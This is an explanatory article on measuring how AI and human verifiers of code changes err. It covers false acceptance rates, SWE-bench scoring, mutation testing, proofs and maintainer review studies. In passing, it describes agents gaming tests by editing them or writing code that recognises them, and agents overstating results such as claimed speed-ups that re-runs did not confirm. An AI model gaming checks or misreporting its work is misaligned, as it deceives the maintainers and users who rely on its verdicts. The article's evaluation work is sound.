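# How to evaluate AI systems that verify software changes

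## What a verifier of software changes does, and how its errors are counted

When someone proposes a change to a software project, another person or a program decides whether to accept it, and a wrong decision can affect users. For most of the history of programming, people made this decision by reading the code. Today AI agents (language models that can edit files and run commands on their own) write a large share of the changes, and automated tests and AI reviewers judge many of them. A verifier is any system that returns a verdict on a proposed change, whether a test suite, a program that checks proofs, an AI reviewer or a combination. Evaluating a verifier means finding out how often it wrongly accepts changes and how often it wrongly rejects them. That requires answering the harder question of who decides what counts as a wrong verdict.

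### The path of a change

A change begins with a specification, which states what the change should do. This is usually an issue, meaning a short bug report or feature request, but it can also be a written requirement or, rarely, a formal statement in mathematical logic. The author then edits the code, and the edited lines make up the patch. From the 1990s, contributors to projects such as the Linux kernel posted their patches to a mailing list as text files and revised them until the maintainer judged them ready (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, opened in 2008 and popularised the pull request, which puts the patch, a discussion of it and a button for merging it in one place.

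Opening a pull request usually starts automated checks, known as continuous integration. A server builds the project with the patch applied and runs its tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. GitHub's service for such automated jobs ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

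If the checks pass, a reviewer reads the patch, asks for corrections, and eventually approves or refuses it. Once the patch is approved, someone with permission to change the project can merge it into the main code, and a later release delivers the merged changes to users. A gate is any point in this process where a verdict allows or blocks a merge or a release. A project can have several gates in a row, which matters for measurement because a reviewer who comes after a test suite sees only the wrong changes that passed the tests.

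Pull requests are used for more than reaching a verdict on a change. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) distinguishes five roles: grouping edits for integration, review, recording the reasons for a change, recording who answers for it, and letting outsiders contribute. The error rates below cover only one part of review, judging whether the code is correct, so a team could use a verifier with very low error rates and still lose its understanding of its own software.

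### How much code is waiting

More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, roughly six times as many as in March, according to GitHub's annual report, as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). These figures count the pull requests opened and don't measure their quality or how long each one waits.

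The evidence on the waiting itself is more limited. Treude and Baltes cite the analytics vendor Faros AI, which used records from 22,000 developers to compare each client organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. Median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-adoption periods, and merges without any review were 31.3% higher. Faros sells tools for this problem, and Treude and Baltes point out that the figure for unreviewed merges is flawed, because a developer who reviews a change inside a conversation with an agent leaves no comment on the pull request, so the change looks unreviewed. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) traced public projects over time and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early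 2026, the usual level for human work. But 40.1% of the agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, and the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The data also end before the summer's surge.

AI reviewers already do some code review. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent, by the company's own count in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. The error rates of these systems therefore matter in practice.

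### A discount at 100 units

A very small program is enough to show what a verifier has to get right. A shop gives 10% off any order of 100 units or more:

```python
# settings.py
DISCOUNT_FROM = 100

# pricing.py
def order_total(units, unit_price):
    total = units * unit_price
    if units >= DISCOUNT_FROM:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Suppose a function should discount orders of 100 units or more, so that at a price of 1 per unit, 99 units cost 99 and 100 units cost 90. If an agent writes `>` instead of `>=`, 100 units cost 100, and every other order costs the same as before. Both versions pass a test suite that tries only orders of 50 and 150 units. The version with `>` is a plausible but wrong patch, which means that it passes the available tests but is incorrect. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to look for boundary mistakes like this in agents' work, because the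 code compiles, the tests pass, and nothing looks odd at first glance.

### Two ways to be wrong

Michael Fagan made an early attempt to measure review. His formal inspections of 1976, held in meetings with a trained moderator, could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Kamalı and colleagues note that the gains varied from place to place. Fagan's figure also leaves out how often the inspectors objected to sound code. An evaluation needs that too, because an inspector who objects to everything misses no errors.

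It helps to treat the verifier as a classifier, a device that sorts changes into two bins, accepted and rejected. To score it, an evaluator needs a reference label for each change, that is, a judgement of "correct" or "wrong" obtained separately from the verdict. Three measures follow:

- false acceptance rate = wrong changes accepted ÷ all wrong changes
- false alarm rate = correct changes rejected ÷ all correct changes
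- balanced accuracy = the average of (1 − false acceptance rate) and (1 − false alarm rate)

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls false acceptance "false success" and balanced accuracy "balanced agreement". It uses "agreement" because a label can be wrong, so matching it shows only agreement with the label.

For example, a verifier might check 1,000 changes, of which 150 are wrong, and accept 40% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the correct ones.

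| | Wrong changes | Correct changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 765 | 825 |
| Rejected | 90 | 85 | 175 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 825 changes, of which 60, or 7.3%, are wrong. Its verdict matches the label in 855 of 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 85.5%. That is barely better than the 85% a verifier would score by accepting every change. The gap is larger in balanced accuracy, which is 75% for this verifier and 50% for one that accepts everything, the same as random guessing.

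Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. If the two rates were reversed, so that the verifier accepted 10% of wrong changes and rejected 40% of correct ones, the score would still be 75%, but the verifier would accept only 15 wrong changes and reject 340 correct ones. A bank might prefer this verifier for code that moves money, but a team polishing the layout of a web page almost certainly would not. The combined score doesn't show which kind of error is more frequent, so the two rates belong beside it in a report.

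An AI reviewer may neither accept nor reject a change. It may return a garbled answer, or it may escalate, which means passing the case to a person or to a stronger check. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count these outcomes. Shen and colleagues treated a malformed verdict as a failure to accept, so it counted as a false alarm on a correct patch but not as an error on a wrong one.

### The same verifier on worse code

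If the share of wrong changes doubles to 300 in 1,000, the same verifier accepts 120 wrong changes and 630 correct ones. Of the 750 accepted changes, 16% are wrong, more than twice the earlier share, although neither error rate has changed.

| Wrong changes per 1,000 | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Correct among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 895 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 150 | 825 | 7.3% | 49% |
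| 300 | 750 | 16.0% | 28% |
| 500 | 650 | 30.8% | 14% |

If *w* is the share of wrong changes coming in, *a* the false acceptance rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of wrong changes among those accepted is *wa* ÷ (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)). Equivalently, the odds that an accepted change is wrong are the incoming odds multiplied by *a* ÷ (1 − *f*), here 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. This factor is the same whatever the quality of the incoming code, so a verifier that worked well for a careful team can let through too many wrong changes once lower-quality agents begin to submit. The last column shows the opposite trend. When wrong changes are rare, nearly every rejection is a false alarm, and developers have good reason to stop reading the rejections.

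The 15% in the example is close to what researchers find in agents' work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, pairs real issues with tests. Shen and colleagues found that 18.6% of the agent patches that passed those tests failed a stricter set. For the web framework Django, the share was 16.7%. They did the same calculation as in the example for an AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, at several effort settings. With 16.7% of incoming Django patches wrong, 83.3% were correct before review, and between 87.5% and 91.2% of those the model accepted were correct. With half of the incoming patches wrong, between 58% and 68% of the accepted patches were correct.

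The two error rates may change when the verifier moves to a new project, though all this assumes they stay the same. A patch that crashes is easier to catch than one that uses `>` where it should use `>=`, so a false acceptance rate measured on obvious faults will understate how often the verifier accepts patches that are plausible but wrong.

### Four ways for the discount to go wrong

The arithmetic depends on the labels being correct, but labels can be unreliable, as the discount function shows. Suppose the issue reads "10% off orders over 100 units", while the shop's contracts promise the discount from 100. A patch that follows the issue literally will overcharge customers who order exactly 100 units, and a verifier that compares the patch with the issue will accept it. The specification is wrong, or at best ambiguous, about orders of that size.

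The author may also change a test to make it pass. An agent whose patch fails a check on an order of 100 units can repair the code, or it can edit the test to expect the full price. Editing the test this way is test gaming, also called reward hacking of tests, which means getting tests to pass in a way that does not meet the specification. GitHub's guide lists removed and skipped tests among its warning signs.

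An approval can also go out of date. The discount threshold, `DISCOUNT_FROM`, is in `settings.py`, so a reviewer can approve `pricing.py` on Monday and another change can set the threshold to 1,000 on Tuesday. The approved file hasn't changed, but an order of 100 units no longer gets its discount. Monday's approval is stale if the gate still accepts it.

Two reviewers can also read the same sentence differently. If one takes "over 100" to include 100, as people often do in loose speech, and the other does not, they return opposite verdicts on identical code. An evaluator measuring how often this happens has to account for the agreement that chance would produce.

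### What should supply the reference label

In each of these cases, someone has to judge whether the change was correct before anyone can count the verifier's mistakes, and it isn't obvious who. That judgment can't come from the same source as the verifier's verdict, because a test suite scored against its own results always has a false acceptance rate of zero.

The choice of label can change a score a lot. After their experiment, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, in most cases because the failing test checked a detail of the official fix that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function. Three went from correct to wrong because the official fix handled an input that the patch did not. These changes raised balanced accuracy at the reviewer's default setting from 66% to 74%,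 although the reviews were the same. Even the corrected labels are open to dispute, since a later reading by an AI model found that, for 32 of the 55 patches still marked wrong, the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Shen and colleagues fixed their rules before rescoring and checked every label, including those that agreed with the reviewer's verdicts. This was the right precaution, but people who have seen the verdicts may still lean towards them.

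Researchers disagree about where the label should come from, and the three main options are executable checks, human judgement and AI reviewers. Under executable checks, a change is correct if it passes tests that its author never saw, or if a proof checker confirms that it satisfies a formal statement. The argument for human judgement is that a specification only records what somebody wanted, and that person, or a competent colleague, can tell when the record is wrong. AI reviewers can read the issue, the code and the surrounding files, run their own experiments, and do so for far more changes than people have time to read.

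The three standards can easily give different verdicts on the discount function. Suppose a hidden test checks that an order of 100 units costs 90, and the patch that uses `>` fails. The manager who set the prices says the discount was only meant for orders above 100, so the patch is fine and the test is wrong. An AI reviewer finds "100 or more" in the shop's published terms and rejects the patch. If the gate accepted the patch, it made an error according to the test and the AI reviewer, but not according to the manager.

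## The case for executable checks: tests and proofs

In the dispute over the discount, the hidden test has an advantage over both the manager and the AI reviewer because anyone can run it again. The manager can still object that 90 is the wrong total for 100 units, but that argument is about one line that everyone can read. Once they settle it, the corrected line applies to every later change.

Tests are also practical to run on every code change. Google ran about 500 million tests a day to check 60,000 code changes, or more than 8,000 runs per change on average (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, 2021).

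An author's description of a patch also can't affect a test's result, because the test takes only the code as input. Agents can describe a patch fluently and confidently whether or not it works, and a reader may believe them. The author can still tamper with the tests or write code that recognises them, so people who favour executable checks rely on held-out tests, which the author never sees.

A bad test is as easy to run and repeat as a good one, so the case for executable checks depends on whether a test suite can reject wrong changes and still accept correct ones that look different from the expected solution.

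### How SWE-bench scored a patch

The best-known scheme for judging AI-written patches comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*. They wanted to label patches without paying anyone to judge them, and they took the labels from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. From about 90,000 pull requests they kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They split each of these into the official fix and the tests that came with it, and ran the tests on the old code, first without the fix and then with it. Two groups of tests matter for scoring:

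- Fail-to-pass tests fail without the fix and pass with it. They check that the problem in the issue is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They check that a patch hasn't broken something that used to work.

Jimenez and colleagues dropped every candidate task without a fail-to-pass test, leaving 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. If the shop's code had originally used `>`, and a customer had complained about an order of exactly 100 units, the test on 100 units would be fail-to-pass and the tests on 50 and 150 units would be pass-to-pass.

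The model sees the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a patch. The evaluator then scores the patch as follows:

1. Restore the project to its state before the official fix, and install it.
2. Add the official tests.
3. Apply the model's patch.
4. Run the tests and record the result of each.
5. Count the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure.

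The two groups also help explain why a patch failed. A patch that passes all the fail-to-pass tests but fails a pass-to-pass test has fixed the issue and broken something else. If a patch passes every pass-to-pass test but no fail-to-pass test, it has probably done nothing useful.

The benchmark is no longer a useful measure of the best models. In 2023 the top model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness, was 80.9%. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score, because models had seen some of the fixes in training and some tests rejected correct patches. The scoring method is still in use. Its main weakness is that developers wrote the tests for one particular fix and had no reason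 to anticipate all the ways somebody else's fix might be wrong.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches errors. A tool makes a small change to the code, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests on it. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives and points to a gap in the suite.

The tests that let the wrong discount through tried orders of 50 and 150 units. At a price of 1 per unit, they give these results for six mutants of `order_total`:

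| Planted fault | 50 units (correct: 50) | 150 units (correct: 135) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 50 | 135 | survives |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 45 | 150 | killed |
| `units * unit_price` becomes `units / unit_price` | 50 | 135 | survives |
| `total * 0.9` becomes `total / 0.9` | 50 | 166.67 | killed |
| the discount line disappears | 50 | 150 | killed |
| `>= DISCOUNT_FROM` becomes `> DISCOUNT_FROM - 1` | 50 | 135 | equivalent |

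The mutant in the last row behaves exactly like the original for whole units, so no test could kill it. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones, which here is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Two non-equivalent mutants survived, one because no test orders exactly 100 units and the other because every test uses a price of 1, at which multiplying and dividing give the same answer. One more test, 100 units at a price of 2 for a total of 180, kills both and raises the score to 100%.

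Even then, the score covers only the faults the tool planted. A mutant that lowers `DISCOUNT_FROM` to 99 would pass all three tests, because none of them checks an order of 99 units. Mutation testing also treats the existing code as correct, so it can't reveal that the shop intended a different threshold.

Petrović and colleagues checked whether planted faults, or mutants, are a good guide to real ones, using 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. They generated mutants in the lines that each bug fix touched, and looked for mutants that the tests missed in the buggy version but caught in the fixed version, where the developers had added new tests. They found at least one for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%. The existing tests had already run the code that introduced these bugs, so measuring line coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, would not have flagged a gap. Of 50 remaining bugs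 that they examined by hand, 23 had no obvious mutation that would have helped, for example because the mistake was in a configuration.

This retrospective evidence shows that a warning would have been available, but a developer might still have ignored it. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that developers at Google at first considered 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. Google's system later mutated only the lines that a change touched, with at most one mutant per line.

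AI models now write many tests too, and the mutation score has a narrower use for these. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more of the real bugs. The correlation across models was between 0.62 and 0.86, depending on how the results were pooled. Within any single model it was weak, so the score may help a team choose a model to write its tests, but it is a poor guide to which of that model's suites to trust.

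Mutation testing couldn't be used when the models worked from the buggy code, because it has to start from passing tests, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that code. Some of the tests also required the buggy behavior. One buggy method wrongly returned "false" when it compared two kinds of text object with the same contents, and a model wrote a test that required "false". An agent that writes a patch and its tests together could therefore earn a high mutation score for tests that require the patch's own bug. This is a good reason to get the tests from someone other than the author of the patch.

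### Stronger tests for patches that had passed

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used planted faults to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. In its two-stage method, GPT-5 does most of the writing.

In the first stage, the model receives the issue, the official fix and the official tests, and writes additional tests. It then revises any that depend on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program traces which lines of code affect the fixed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

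In the second stage, the model writes variants of the official fix that contain a subtle fault and still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the official fix. If a faulty variant passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If the new tests reject a variant that behaves correctly, the model loosens the test responsible.

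Yu and colleagues then ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, written by 30 leading agents. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. For example, one Django task required the patch to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text, so a password stored as a number had to be converted first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it.

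The faulty variants contributed more than the extra coverage. The model's initial tests rejected at least one patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the missing lines raised this to 198, and adding the faulty variants raised it to 251. Coverage alone is a weak standard because a test can run a line of code without checking the result closely. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attempt, also used a language model to write extra tests, but these rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

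The reliability of the 19.8% depends on the official fixes, since the new tests come from them. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with tests that still enforced details of the official fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the result. Without the 53 tasks, there are 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of all the patches. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks, whereas a false alarm rate would be the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

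Shen and colleagues took their first labels from these tests and later changed 11 of them. According to the revised labels, eight of the 60 patches the tests rejected were correct, and three of the 30 they accepted were wrong. The strengthened tests accept about four times as many patches as they reject. If these small samples are typical, the tests accept more wrong patches than they reject correct ones, and the true share of wrong patches could be above a fifth.

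Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the same method lowered the agents' scores by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Some tests aren't repeatable, even though repeatability is the first advantage people claim for tests. A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next although the code hasn't changed. Common causes are timing, random numbers and network connections. To measure flakiness, an evaluator runs the suite many times on the same revision and counts the tests that give mixed results.

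Even rare chance failures add up, because a patch has to pass every test. Suppose a suite has 52 tests, about as many as a typical SWE-bench task, and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, a correct patch fails the suite 1 − 0.999<sup>52</sup> of the time, or about 5%. If each test fails once in 100 runs, a correct patch fails 41% of the time.

Rare flakiness takes many runs to find. A test that fails once in 100 runs has only a 3% chance of failing in any of three runs, and an evaluator would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Shen and colleagues ran both sets of tests three times on each of their 90 patches, and every patch got the same label each time. They had first replaced four patches based on this check, three of them needlessly because of an error in reading the results. This is decent evidence that labels are stable across the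 sample as a whole, but it is weak evidence for any single patch, since a label that changes in one run out of 20 would still come out the same in all three runs 86% of the time.

Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the change if any attempt succeeds. With up to three attempts, a false alarm rate of 5% falls to about 0.01%. But some wrong patches cause intermittent failures. A patch with a timing bug that shows up in half of all runs will pass 50% of the time with one attempt and 87.5% of the time with up to three. Rerunning the test on the old code as well is safer. If it fails there about as often, the patch probably didn't cause the failure.

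Other failures depend on the machine. OpenAI noted that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Epoch AI, a research group, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because a test needs network access. Rerunning a test on the same machine may give the same failure every time, so the evaluator has to try a second machine to expose the problem.

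### What a proof covers, and what it assumes

Tests only sample the possible inputs. Three well-chosen orders are enough to kill the five mutants of `order_total`, but the shop could receive any number of other orders. A machine-checked proof covers all of them. The author first writes a formal statement of what the function should do, here for every whole number of units *n* and every price *p*:

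- if *n* ≥ 100, the total is 0.9 × *n* × *p*
- if *n* < 100, the total is *n* × *p*

The author then writes an argument that the code meets the statement, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. For the correct function, the argument is short. When *n* ≥ 100, the condition in the code is true, so the discount line runs and the result is 0.9 × *n* × *p*. When *n* < 100, the condition is false, so the total stays at *n* × *p*.

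The version with `>` has no such proof. At *n* = 100, the statement requires 90 × *p* but the code returns 100 × *p*, and these are equal only if the price is zero. Trying to prove the statement for every case leads to this one, so nobody has to think of testing an order of 100 units.

Proofs also suit AI-written code because the checker verifies every step, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A language model can try many bad proofs without doing harm if the checker rejects them. Writing proofs by hand is slow and expensive, but a model could take over that work. If the checker has no faults, the false acceptance rate measured against the formal statement is zero. The false alarm rate is harder to measure because an author may fail to find a proof for correct code. A gate should therefore escalate a change that lacks a proof, and reject it only if someone has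 found an input that breaks the statement.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The statement has to describe what people want. If it says *n* > 100, the version with `>` has a valid proof, and formal statements can contain mistakes like any other specification.
- The mathematics has to match the way the program runs. The proof above uses exact numbers, while Python stores most decimals as close approximations. For 100 units at a price of 1.10, the function returns 99.00000000000001. A proof about the real program would have to allow for rounding, or the shop could count in whole cents.
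- Everything outside the function has to stay as the proof assumes. The proof takes `DISCOUNT_FROM` to be 100, and a change to `settings.py` makes it irrelevant.
- The proof has to be complete. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for a missing step, with a warning, or add an unproved assumption, so the evaluator has to look for both.

The checker, the hardware and the software that runs the program also have to work. Ordinary tests run the actual program on a machine, so they remain useful after a proof. A test that checks that the total is exactly 99 would have exposed the rounding error.

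### Turning a review comment into a test

Reviewers raise many points that never reach a test suite, and some of these can become tests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark built from human comments on real pull requests to measure whether AI reviewers notice the same problems as human reviewers. Comparing the wording of the comments doesn't show this. In one pull request to a chatbot library, a human reviewer pointed out that an input of `[1]` would crash a function that should return "false". OpenAI's Codex described the same crash in other words, and the two comments scored zero for similarity on a standard measure of shared phrases.

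Zhang and colleagues built the tests from 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. A language model, GPT-5.2, kept the 595 comments that named a concrete problem a test could confirm. For each one, the model tried to write a test that failed on the code under review and passed on the later version in which the developers had addressed the comment. This worked for 481 comments. Finally, a coding agent tried to fix the code using each human comment, without seeing the test. Zhang and colleagues kept the 234 tests that the agent's repaired code passed, so that a later failure could be attributed to the review rather than to the agent's skill.

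To score an AI reviewer, they give it the pull request and pass its comments to the same coding agent. If the revised code passes the test, the reviewer gets credit for the issue. They ran four tools:

| Reviewer | Comments written | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect the source text (192) | All tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
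| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together the four tools caught 97 of the 234 issues, or 41.5%. The human reviewers score 100%, but only because the tests come from their comments and Zhang and colleagues discarded those that the agent couldn't act on. A fair comparison would need a second group of people to review the same code without seeing the first group's comments.

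The benchmark also measures only one kind of error, because a tool loses nothing by making additional comments, whether they are valuable or wrong. Claude Code wrote four times as many as Codex. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. The tools had often found real problems that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. A score of 20% or 30% on c-CRAB therefore shows limited overlap with human reviewers and doesn't mean the tool's other comments are bad.

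### Scoring design and maintainability separately

A common objection to tests is that code can pass all of them and still be badly designed, or so tangled that people are afraid to change it a year later. Defenders of executable checks can accept this and score correctness and design separately. For a shop's software, that means one score for whether it charges the right amount and another for whether a new employee can follow the code. A combined score would let a tidy patch make up for a wrong price. A gate can require the tests to pass first and then apply a second standard to the design.

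Executable tests can also check part of that second standard. The 192 c-CRAB tests that inspect the source text look for a particular change in the code without running it. For example, one reviewer wanted a patch to detect Google's Colab service the same way the existing code did, and a simple text search could check for that. The AI reviewers did poorly on this sort of comment, passing between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests on maintainability, perhaps because a project's conventions are rarely written down where a tool can find them.

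Tests on the source text can accept only one solution where several would do. In the PostHog project, a human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit and suggested raising it to 400. The test checked for the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit. The human's solution was better, but a test like this would also reject an equally good third solution. When two of the paper's authors compared 50 of the tests with the comments behind them, they agreed in 84% of cases. Some of the disagreements came from tests that fitted one implementation too closely.

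The first filter removed 718 of the 1,313 comments, so these never became tests. Some were thanks, questions or small talk, but others were objections that no test could reliably confirm. A warning that a design will be hard to change next year may well be one of these objections.

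## The case for people's judgement

Some objections never become tests because they depend on knowledge the developers have never written down. In the Thoth project, GitHub's coding agent Copilot postponed loading some large libraries until the program received its first INIT command. Copilot reported that start-up loading fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13, and a test of the loading time would probably have passed. The maintainer, a developer who decides what enters the project, closed the pull request within a few hours because "there is always an INIT". Every session would still load the libraries, only slightly later. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a similar one from GitButler, where Copilot built a cache for users' names and email addresses. The maintainer turned it down because the project's query system could already do the caching.

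On this view, a change is correct if the people responsible for the project would accept it once they understood what it does. They know what the software is for and which parts they plan to replace, and they will have to work with the code afterwards. When a test disagrees with the intention behind it, as in the dispute over an order of 100 units, the manager who set the prices can settle which is wrong, which running the test again would not do.

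Executable checks also depend on this judgement, since SWE-bench's fixes and tests come from pull requests that maintainers had chosen to merge.

### Why counting merges isn't enough

Merges are the easiest of people's verdicts to collect, since GitHub records every one, but a maintainer can merge a change without checking whether it works. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 attempts by agents to make public projects faster and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Nobody can confirm a speed-up by reading the code, so people's judgement of speed-ups is weak evidence unless someone also measures them.

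Maintainers also accepted the fixes more often when their project had a history with the agent. They accepted 37% in projects where the agent was new and 70% where they had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. A long record may reflect good earlier work, but it is weak evidence that the next patch is correct. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and likewise found that the submitter's characteristics dominated the outcome.

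Many merges also reflect one person's decision. Raida and Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology found that a single developer reviewed and corrected the agent's work in 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Their data exclude reverts and repairs after the merge, which might have exposed bad decisions.

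Reviewers have good reasons to care who submitted a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they were more willing to review AI-written changes when a human contributor explained them, had tested them and would maintain them after merging. These are sensible conditions for deciding what to review, but a patch can be correct without meeting any of them. An evaluator who wants a label for the code itself should therefore hide the author's identity and ask maintainers to review the change properly.

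### What maintainers made of patches that passed the tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. By METR's counts for each model, 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only for a side check.

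The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state before the official fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They also estimated how far along each patch was towards being ready to merge. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, only that humans had written some of them. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

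People are inconsistent, so METR measured how often these maintainers would refuse work that was good enough. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the originals about 90% of the way to a mergeable change, which suggests that many of the refusals were over minor problems.

### How the adjustment works

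METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for the original patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The adjustment doesn't change the test scores, because all the original patches pass the tests.

The models' scores were on average 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests before the adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 22.7%. Dividing 22.7% by 0.68 gives about 33.4%, which is 24.2 points below 57.6%. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would refuse. The side check supports this assumption, since maintainers accepted such a patch on only one of 27 tasks, though METR hadn't chosen those tasks at random.

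By the same figures, maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. In its own summary, METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of them.

The division treats the 32% of originals that the maintainers refused as their false alarm rate, and it assumes that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, the share of good patches among those that passed the tests would be (39 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or about 50%, instead of 58%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, so the size of the gap is less certain than it looks, but the gap is substantial for any baseline in that range.

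### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorted the refusals into three main categories, with a few left unclassified:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has a bug.
- Broken code elsewhere: the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- Code quality: the patch is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Refusals in the first two categories matter most for evaluating a verifier, because they involve plausible but wrong patches that the tests accepted. The mix of categories varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

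The choice of judge also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgement.

METR is cautious about its findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The maintainers also lacked the projects' automated checks, which wouldn't run on the old code, and knew only that the patches had passed some tests. They may have recognised some of the original patches, or guessed from the style that an AI had written others. The study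 covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

### Two ways to score review comments

METR's maintainers judged whole changes, but many AI reviewers write comments, so an evaluator has to decide which comments were worth making. Two benchmarks rely on people's judgement for this, one using what human reviewers wrote and the other what authors chose to fix.

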